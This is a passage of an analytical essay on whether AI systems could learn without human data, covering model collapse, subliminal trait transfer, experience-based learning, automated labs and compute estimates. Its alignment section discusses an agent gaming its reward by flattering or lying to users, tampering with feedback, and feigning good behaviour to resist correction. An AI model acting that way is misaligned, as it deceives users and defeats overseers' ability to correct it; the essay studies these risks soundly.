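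This is the simplest form of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 with language models and simpler statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these experiments were unrealistic because they kept the amount of data constant and always drew it from the latest model. Text on the internet accumulates, and old pages remain when a new model comes out.

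Researchers trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model learned only from stories by the previous one, the error kept rising, and by the eighth round the stories contained invented words such as "possibilitant". When each new batch was added to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so access to the original data protected the later models even though that data was machine-written.

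Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *E* be the error of the first model. If new data replaces old data, the expected error after *n* generations is *nE*. If the data accumulates, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*. After 100 generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 100, while keeping it has multiplied it by about 1.63. The reason is that the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

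The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but a model whose error is bounded isn't necessarily improving. In image models, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic data eventually outweighs the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and lists regularly adding new real data as another remedy.

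As of 2026, model collapse looks avoidable for developers who have human text. They can keep that text, filter out poor machine-written pages and use synthetic data that stays close to human sources, as the developers of several recent models do. A population of AI systems that started blank would have no such text. It would need records of its own observations, or a verifier to reject its mistakes, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

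### Traits the data doesn't show

Models can also pass on traits that neither a person nor a simple filter would notice in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any answer containing anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining numbers sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

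Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. From the same starting point, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which can affect behaviour unrelated to numbers. They didn't find the effect between models that started with different random parameters.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. Before training, a model from the Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent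 without them.

More recent results suggest that subliminal learning isn't just a product of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model even when they trained all the parameters. It also occurred, though usually far more weakly, between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or design. Across many training settings, they counted the students that favoured the animal more than every comparable student without a biased teacher. With identical starting models, 97 per cent of students did so, and in half of these the animal's probability rose by at least 35 percentage points. Between models of different designs, only 14 per cent did, and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

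Some of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in their small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent remained in a larger model family. More data can strengthen the signal. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Removing the first token in each example at which the teacher differed from the original student lowered the score with 60,000 examples only to 7.1.

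Because models with the same origin are so similar, they can most easily pool what they learn in the way Hinton describes. They also seem to pick up one another's quirks most easily, which makes them poor checks on each other. The experiments so far mostly concern harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and false beliefs might not spread as readily. If they did, a group of machines could at least discover some errors, such as a wrong melting point, by measuring again.

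## Could machines learn about the world by their own experience?

A machine that can take its own measurements can learn facts that no closed system could work out. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes that AI systems should learn mostly this way. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They expect machines to gather far more data by acting than people have ever recorded.

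### Why human data might hold machines back

Their most practical complaint is that human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out. They also say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though the essay gives no measurements to support this.

Imitation also passes on people's mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that a machine trained on the writings of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the writings of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. A machine that only matches experts' answers can't do this. Having experts grade the machine's ideas doesn't solve the problem. If a chemist scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the machine gets no credit for a good idea that the chemist fails to appreciate.

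This is a strong argument against relying on imitation alone, but it gives little support for starting without human text. The physicists who replaced Newton's theory had all studied it first. The essay's main example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, also began with human work, about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

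### Four changes to how machines learn

Silver and Sutton want agents to have long streams of experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. An agent with a continuous stream could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, see which advice worked, and accept a short-term loss for a later gain.

They also want the agent to act and observe beyond conversation. It might run programs, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. This would let it look for evidence that nobody has written down.

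Their third proposal is to ground rewards in consequences. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who predicts from the recipe that it will be good gives a prejudgement, though both are human opinions. Other grounded rewards include crop yields, carbon dioxide levels, profits and the strength of a material.

Finally, agents should plan by predicting the effects of their actions with a world model, like the one DreamerV3 learned for Minecraft. A health assistant might predict how recommending a gym would change a person's heart rate, compare that with the effect of recommending a podcast, and correct the model when it saw the real result. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect agents to find better ones.

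People still have a large part in this, most obviously in choosing the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network that turns measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal. The agent learns to earn that reward, while the user's feedback adjusts the network.

Suppose a fitness assistant earns one point for every thousand steps on the user's watch and one for every hour of sleep. With 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep, it earns 15 points. It could earn 25 by persuading the user to shake the watch until it records another 10,000 steps. If the user then complains of being no fitter, the network can give less weight to steps and more to resting heart rate. A few such complaints could guide a great deal of learning, which is why Silver and Sutton say a small amount of human data may be enough.

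Many of their grounded signals also depend on human institutions. They suggest rewarding a language tutor according to its pupil's exam results, but somebody has to write the exam and decide which answers are right. A thermometer conveys much less human knowledge, though people still built it and chose where to put it. The essay therefore describes machines that learn mostly, but not entirely, without human-supplied data, and Silver's company wants to rely on such data even less.

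### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). The company calls its planned system a "superlearner". Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe an agent that would discover everything from basic movement to new science "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitation. They think the agent could rediscover language, mathematics and technology, then go beyond them.

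Silver himself puts less emphasis on rediscovery in his published statements. In an announcement by the chip company NVIDIA, he says that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know. He wants to solve the harder problem of "how to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves". A system could do this without meeting the same-facts standard.

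The announcement says the two companies are designing hardware and software for models that learn "through simulation and experience". Such models have to act, observe the result, score it and update themselves in a continuous loop, which puts different demands on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does. In June 2026, Ineffable and Google Cloud also announced that Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud as its preferred computing supplier (Google Cloud, 2026).

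Nobody outside the company can yet judge how well the approach works. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast from summer 2026, found no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations, and none seem to have appeared by early October. Its median forecast for a first public result is February 2028. FutureSearch thinks that result will most likely involve games or other simulated environments, partly because several early employees have worked on them.

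### What can a simulated world teach?

One objection to learning in simulation is that people build the simulator, so a machine that learns there is learning what they put in. For example, an agent in a simulated room could accurately measure the acceleration of falling objects as 9.8 metres per second squared by dropping enough balls, but it would only have recovered a number that a programmer typed. If the programmer had typed 12, the agent would have learned 12 just as confidently.

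Like any closed system, the superlearner would need outside evidence to determine which of many possible laws of physics hold in our world. This is a serious problem for Huang and Lin's suggestion that it might derive the laws from first principles.

The objection is weaker when a simulator's rules are short but their consequences are hard to work out, as in Go. Chemistry may be similar, because the basic equations for electrons and atomic nuclei fit on a page and in principle determine how most chemicals behave. A machine that used them to find a useful new compound would have made that discovery itself, even though the equations came from physicists.

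Nobody can solve these equations exactly for most substances. An electron's spin has two basic states, so describing the spins of *n* electrons can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 electrons that is about 10¹⁵, not counting the numbers needed to describe their positions. Chemists therefore use approximations, many of them tuned to match measurements. A learner in such a simulator would inherit both the measurements and the errors of the approximations, and might learn to exploit those errors.

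A simulator can also be useful without being accurate. In 2019 OpenAI used only simulation to train a system to handle a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. For the trained system, the real hand was then like one more variation. It solved the cube in about 60 per cent of attempts after a moderate scramble, and 20 per cent after the hardest. People still supplied much of what it needed, including an ordinary algorithm that worked out which faces to turn.

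Simulation could also be used to teach a machine how to investigate. DeepMind tried this in 2023 with AdA, an agent that acted in a virtual world of simple objects. Each task had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touched. The agent had several attempts at a new task and could remember its earlier attempts, but its parameters didn't change. It learned to experiment, and adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. A larger version might eventually meet the ability standard of parity, because a machine that can work out the rules of an invented world might do the same in ours.

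But real objects rarely behave as neatly as those in AdA's world. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement-learning agents "did not leap the gap" from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of reality. Ineffable hasn't publicly explained how its agents would cross that gap.

### A world larger than any simulator

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They also want machines to learn continually from experience, but distrust simulation much more than Silver seems to. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every machine has to rely on approximations and keep updating them. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

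One reason to believe the hypothesis is that the world contains other learners. A machine with a trillion parameters can't store a complete model of a city where thousands of similar machines are learning and changing their behaviour. Building a bigger machine doesn't help much if everyone else builds one too. On this view, a delivery robot should learn the streets it is using now and relearn them when they change, rather than try to learn the city once and for all.

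Standard neural networks are bad at learning continually. They may lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It was right about 89 per cent of the time on an early task, but only about 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the network able to learn by regularly giving new random values to a small number of rarely used units.

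Sutton claims that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured how well the network learned new tasks, not how well it remembered old ones. A machine would need to do both to accumulate as much knowledge as humanity has.

The big world hypothesis doesn't rule out Silver's plan, since an agent could start in a simulator and keep learning after it left. But if Sutton and Javed are right, no simulator could supply all the knowledge that people have. Their own approach would have a blank machine learn in the real world. It couldn't try dangerous things thousands of times there, as it could in a simulator, so it may need people to protect and teach it at first.

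### Learning by watching

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of Advanced Machine Intelligence, wants machines to learn mainly by watching. A reward provides very little information. A robot that spends a minute trying to open a door may learn only that it failed, whereas a minute of video contains thousands of details that a model can try to predict. LeCun has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake and learning by prediction to the cake itself.

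LeCun also argues that text is a small part of what people learn from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes per second. The total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly nine times the size of DeepSeek-V4's training text at four bytes per token. But most of those bytes are repetitive. Using Epoch's much lower figure of 30 tokens per second of video, the child has received far less data than the model. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because prediction is possible only where one part of the data resembles another.

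His method avoids predicting every pixel. No model can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, and trying to would waste most of its effort. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he helped to develop in 2025, instead learns to reduce

‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)‖

Here *x* is a video with parts hidden and *y* is the whole video. The encoder *E* turns the visible parts into a list of numbers, and the predictor *P* uses this list to guess the numbers for the hidden parts. *E*′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. It could also produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the prediction perfect but useless. The slower copy helps prevent this.

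Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it what actions do. To move an object, it chose actions by comparing their predicted results with a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and moved objects in 65 to 80 per cent of trials when people also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps.

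This doesn't meet the standard of learning without human-supplied data, because people chose what to film, filmed it, and steered the robots by remote control to make the recordings. But video contains a great deal that nobody has put into words. Footage of a river shows how water moves around a rock, whether or not the person filming understood it. If robots did the filming, LeCun's method would need far less from people, although watching alone often can't show what causes what. Someone who sees a barometer fall before every storm might think the barometer causes the rain, until they push the needle down and no rain follows.

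### Robots that learn by trying

Robots have learned from their own trials for years, mostly about their own bodies and nearby objects. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described a group of up to 14 robotic arms that made more than 800,000 attempts to pick things up. Software, not people, judged each attempt by checking whether the gripper had closed on something and comparing pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped the object back in. The arms learned to correct their movements as they reached. People provided the bins, the objects and the test of success, but not examples of how to grasp.

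A robot can sometimes learn with much less practice. In a 2022 experiment called DayDreamer, Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues used an algorithm related to DreamerV3 to control a four-legged robot that started on its back. After about an hour in the real world, with no simulator or demonstrations, the robot could roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. The researchers had already divided the problem into steps by writing a reward that favoured being upright, then standing, then moving forward.

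Developers of more capable robots have returned to using human data, as happened with Dreamer 4. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It learned first from large amounts of existing data and from people operating robots, then from its own attempts, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. The company reports that learning from experience more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks. This is good evidence that robots can learn things from their own attempts that they don't learn from demonstrations.

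None of these robots discovered anything about the world that people didn't already know. A five-year-old knows how to grasp a toy and get up after a fall. But a machine would need such skills to study the world without help, because it would have to handle its own experimental equipment.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots have found facts that were new to science. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues presented Adam, a robot that studied yeast. It used a model of the yeast's metabolism to suggest which genes might produce certain enzymes, then grew different strains to test its guesses, and confirmed 12 of them. Adam could identify gaps in human knowledge only because biologists had supplied the metabolic model and databases of genes from other organisms.

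A more ambitious system, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and heating them. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues originally reported in *Nature* in 2023 that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. The A-Lab chose recipes, ran the furnaces, and examined the results with X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal. When a recipe failed, it used what it had learned about the reactions to choose another.

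The A-Lab depended heavily on human knowledge. Its targets came from databases of computer calculations, and its first recipes came from models trained on published papers. Those recipes produced 35 of the 41 reported successes, and the laboratory's own trial and error produced the other six.

In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that its automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was often unreliable. They also thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted. Two metals might each have their own positions in an ordered crystal but share those positions at random in a disordered one, and the two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns.

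Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but not of the claim to have made new materials. The mistake also illustrates a problem with simulators. The calculations behind the targets describe crystals at absolute zero, where atoms tend to be orderly, whereas the heat of a furnace tends to mix them. The A-Lab's measurements could have exposed the error, but it interpreted them by looking for the structures it expected.

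Recent successes have involved quantities that are easier to measure. In 2025 Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a laboratory that improves enzymes. A model suggests changes, robots make and test the altered enzymes, and another model learns from the results. After four rounds over four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants tested, one altered enzyme was 26 times as active as the original at neutral pH. People had chosen the original enzyme and designed the test. The first model had learned from millions of natural protein sequences. Evolution produced these sequences, but they are still human-supplied data because biologists recorded them.

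In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used an automated laboratory to make a protein outside living cells for 40 per cent less than the previous best cost. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Staff still loaded the chemicals and helped with the procedures. The result concerned one protein and one production method, so it may not apply widely. But the recipe was new, and GPT-5 could not have found it by reading alone.

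These laboratories show that machines can acquire new contingent information through experiment, but not that a blank machine could. Each started with a question, a way to measure the answer and a large body of relevant knowledge, all of which came from people or from data that people had collected. A blank machine would first have to discover that chemicals exist and then find a reason to mix them.

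### Who decides what the machine should want?

A machine that teaches itself about the world also needs a goal. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton don't know how to give such a machine an acceptable one. He considers this gap dangerous because he takes seriously the idea that reinforcement learning could produce very powerful machines.

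A Go program can earn its reward only by winning, but a reward in the real world depends on sensors, software and people, and an agent may find a way to influence any of them. The fitness assistant could get a higher score by having the user shake the watch. Also rewarding it for the user's satisfaction would discourage this trick, but a more capable agent could flatter the user, lie about their health or tamper with the record of their feedback.

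Silver and Sutton hope that people could notice such problems and correct the reward over time. In the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, they suggest, signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it got that far. Byrnes objects that an agent clever enough to foresee the correction might try to prevent it. An agent that wants paperclips would expect fewer of them if people changed its goal, so it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

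People also learn by trial and error, and most of them care about others. Byrnes thinks this depends partly on innate drives that make kindness feel rewarding and other people's suffering unpleasant. Nobody yet knows how to write those drives as a reward function. Raising a machine in a kind family would not necessarily make it kind, since it might learn only that appearing kind is useful.

The closest thing to a reply is in the essay itself, where Silver and Sutton point out that people set imperfect goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They also think that a continually learning agent could recognise when it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and that slow experiments in the physical world might limit how quickly AI could improve itself. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". These points are sensible for agents that people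 can still overrule, but they don't answer Byrnes's worry about agents that can resist correction, and an agent could recognise distress without wanting to prevent it.

Starting without human text could make the problem harder. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of what people consider cruel or unfair, even if that doesn't make it care. A machine without that training would have to learn this by dealing with people, possibly after it had become good at achieving its goals. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that abandoning human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, so developers might also find it harder to tell what goals the machine had learned.

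## What computing power, energy and time would it take?

There is no accepted estimate of how much computation a machine would need to reach human-level knowledge from a blank start. Nobody has built such a machine or knows which method would work, so every figure rests on an analogy. Estimates based on two common analogies, one person's lifetime of learning and the whole of animal evolution, differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷. The machine would also need time, because some facts about the world take years to observe.

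### Estimates from biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works through several such analogies. The anchors are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each is active roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate is that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to match this. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to peak productivity, so the total is

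10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra doubted that this would be enough. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes but was far from transformative. Babies may also be born with some knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like. She therefore multiplied the requirement by about a thousand, then raised it again to about 10²⁸, because some company would probably have built such a system already if much less were enough.

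The person in the calculation also learns mostly from other people, so 10²⁴ FLOP is closer to the amount of computation needed to absorb knowledge than the amount needed to discover it.

Cotra's largest estimate is based on the computation performed during evolution. The first animals with nerve cells lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took nematodes, a group of tiny worms, as typical of the animals since then. She assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

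Cotra also made estimates for neural networks, which depend heavily on how soon the model gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets it at once, whereas a model learning to run a farm may have to wait a year. A year has about 30 million seconds, so if the model runs throughout, a year-long lesson takes about 30 million times as much computation as a one-second lesson. Her median estimate is 10³¹ FLOP when feedback typically takes half a minute, and 10³⁸ when it takes a year. The difference would be smaller if the model could act briefly and then stop computing until the result came in.

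Critics questioned whether these quantities, such as the number of worms in the sea, have any bearing on how much computation an AI needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and noticed that its forecast for better algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition.

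That forecast turned out to be the main error. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold. But this error affects when developers could afford a given amount of computation, not how much a machine would need. (The same article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹.)

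For a blank machine, a bigger problem with the evolution anchor is that it counts the animals' brains but not the computing needed to simulate their surroundings. Doubling the total would provide another 10²⁵ FLOP a second for this, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That might be enough for a good video game, but nobody knows whether intelligence would evolve in one. Adding more computers would speed up the process only to a point, because each generation depends on the one before. At a million times normal speed, 600 million years of evolution would still take 600 years.

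Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on the answer. This is the most sensible way to use it here, although the estimate based on evolution is not a safe upper limit. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make such an estimate, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually quick. Cotra gave a probability of about 10 per cent that the algorithms of 2020 would need more computation than her evolution estimate.

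### Counting every human life

Human knowledge came from many people over many generations, so a closer analogy is all the thinking people have ever done. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each of them performed 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be about 1.2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

The number of births is uncertain, since no population data exist for more than 99 per cent of human existence. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) could not reproduce the bureau's figure and questions the low life expectancy behind it, while Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* suggests the figure is far too small. Allowing 32 years for each person is also too generous, because many died as children. But a tenfold error in either direction would be small compared with the gap between 10²⁴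 and 10⁴¹.

As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have used more, but their developers often don't disclose the amount. The estimate for all human lives is about 230 million times Epoch AI's figure. If training runs grew fivefold every year, close to the recent rate, they would reach that estimate in about 12 years.

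Discovery probably requires much less than 10³⁵ FLOP. People do most of their thinking about everyday tasks, and most of what they learn is already known to somebody else. Every child has to learn to walk and talk, whereas machines that can copy one another's parameters would need to learn such things only once. People have also made many discoveries more than once because they had lost the first result or never heard of it. Suppose that ten million lifetimes of thought, about one for each full-time researcher in the world today, would be enough to discover everything worth keeping. The total would then be 10³¹ FLOP, which training runs growing fivefold a year would reach in a little over six years.

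The estimate may also be too low, because it doesn't count the computation needed to produce the brain's inherited design and assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person. If the machine needed a thousand times as much computation, as Cotra assumed for one lifetime of learning, the total would rise to 10³⁸. The estimate also leaves out the physical part of experiments. A chemist can mix two liquids and see what they do, but a machine without a laboratory would have to simulate the reaction, which can take far more computation than thinking about the result.

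### How much electricity would it take?

Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and uses about 1,000 watts. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, and cooling and other equipment also use power, so a generous round figure for a whole data centre is 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, matching the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second takes 1,000 watts, whereas the brain runs on about 20 watts.

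One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. The estimates so far would need roughly these amounts of electricity:

| What the estimate counts | FLOP | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Epoch's largest training run, September 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.14 |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ | 2.8 |
| Ten million lifetimes | 10³¹ | 2,800 |
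| Every human life | 1.2 × 10³⁵ | 33 million |
| Animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 28 trillion |

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. At that rate, they would take almost 80,000 years to use the amount estimated for every human life. Even all the world's electricity, about 31,000 TWh a year, would take more than a thousand years to add up to that amount.

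The amount of computation in the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for 12 years. If chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the electricity needed for the largest run would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from 0.14 TWh, a single run would use about 290 TWh after six years. After ten years it would need about 47,000 TWh, one and a half times as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

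Better algorithms could greatly change this. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute to 3.6-fold growth in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms. If both continued, effective compute would grow 230 million times in about eight years. With the same improvement in chips, the last training run would use about 300 TWh, less than all data centres used in 2024.

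This calculation is too optimistic for a blank machine. The threefold improvement comes from systems that learn from human text, and some of it may reflect better ways to choose that text, which would not help a machine that has none. The estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP also assumes that the machine already learns as efficiently as a brain, so algorithms might have to improve a great deal before the calculation applied.

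### What have blank learners cost so far?

AlphaGo Zero shows how much computation learning one subject from scratch can take. In its longer run, it played 29 million games against itself. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is about 5.8 billion moves. The program ran 1,600 simulations to choose each one, for a total of about 9.3 × 10¹² network evaluations. Based on the network's size, each evaluation took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so self-play used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the network on the results added little.

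AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used about a third of the computation Cotra estimates for a human lifetime, in which a professional learns Go and much else. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played about 400 times as many in that run. The shorter run used about a twelfth as much computation as the longer one and was enough for superhuman play.

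If each subject took as much computing power to learn as Go, a thousand subjects would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the largest training run in Epoch's 2025 estimates. Computing power is therefore probably not the main obstacle in subjects that resemble games. But a learner that needs 400 times as much practice as a person would be at a serious disadvantage in a subject where each attempt is a medical trial.

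The zero-data experiment by Cowsik and colleagues covers more kinds of data but is much harder to extrapolate. The part of the error on English that computation can remove shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.123), where *C* is the amount of computation. Training their largest learner took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, 6*ND*, not counting the network that wrote its programs.

Now suppose someone runs the same method with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred million times as much. The removable part of the error would fall to

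(10⁸)^(−0.123) ≈ 0.10

of its present size. With the 10³⁵ FLOP of the human-lives estimate, it would fall to about 0.01. If the trend held, then, a self-play run as large as the biggest ordinary training run would get rid of about nine-tenths of the error that computation can remove.

How good the model would be depends mostly on the floor, the error that would remain however much computation was used. Suppose the model now scores 5 bits per byte on English. The larger run would bring the score down to 4.1 if the floor is 4, or to 2.3 if the floor is 2. Models trained on human text do far better than either. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports scores on mathematics problems of 0.89 bits per byte after 10²¹ FLOP of training and 0.59 after 10²⁴. These are a company's figures for its own models on a different test, so they give only a rough sense of scale. But they suggest that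 a blank model with a floor of even 2 would remain well behind models that had used a tiny fraction of its computation.

Extending a curve a hundred million times beyond the data is also risky. The two exponents for photographs give very different predictions. With 0.066, the larger run would leave about 30 per cent of the removable error, and with 0.145, about 7 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the method had not reached its limit. When Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from different stages of self-play, those given later programs learned more structure and predicted text, sound and images better. However, the researchers think much larger models may need a more expressive programming language, in which the generator can build on its earlier ideas. The curve can't show whether progress would stall without such a language.

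### Facts that take years to learn

Collecting facts from the world can be slow, however much computing power a machine has. If a machine designs a new artificial hip, for example, it can't confirm that the hip lasts 15 years in a patient until 15 years after the operation. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do 15 million years' worth of human thinking in that time, but it wouldn't get the result any sooner.

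Adding patients helps only if the risk of failure stays the same as the hip ages. If one hip in a hundred fails every year, 150,000 patients followed for one year will have about 1,500 failures, about as many as 10,000 patients followed for 15 years. But if the hip wears slowly and only starts to fail in its twelfth year, a one-year trial will record almost no failures.

Engineers can speed up the wear on an artificial joint. A person takes very roughly a million steps a year on each leg, and a test machine that bends the joint once a second can get through 15 years of steps in about six months. But the test can miss problems that involve the rest of the body. Artificial hips with metal surfaces did well in such machines, but about one in eight of a widely used model, DePuy's ASR, needed replacing within five years. DePuy recalled it in 2010.

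Other tests use heat to speed up ageing. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 degrees of warming. At 50 degrees above its normal temperature, a plastic would age 2⁵ = 32 times as fast, so a test could cover 40 years in 15 months. This works only if the heat speeds up the reactions that normally age the plastic without starting new ones, as boiling does in an egg.

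Testing a medicine can take much longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A much more intelligent designer might have saved most of those two days, but the company would still have had to manufacture the vaccine, give it to thousands of volunteers and wait for enough people in the trial to fall ill.

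A field of wheat usually gives one harvest a year. Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year indoors by keeping the lights on for most of the day. This speeds up breeding, but it doesn't show how a new variety will cope with a real drought, or what growing it will do to the soil over several decades. Rothamsted, a research station in England, has been comparing fertilisers on the same field of wheat since 1843.

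Some knowledge also requires expensive instruments. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion and took more than 20 years to plan and build. A blank machine that could order parts from human factories would need about as much money and time. Without those factories, it would first have to learn to make glass, metals and electronics, and each of those industries depends on others.
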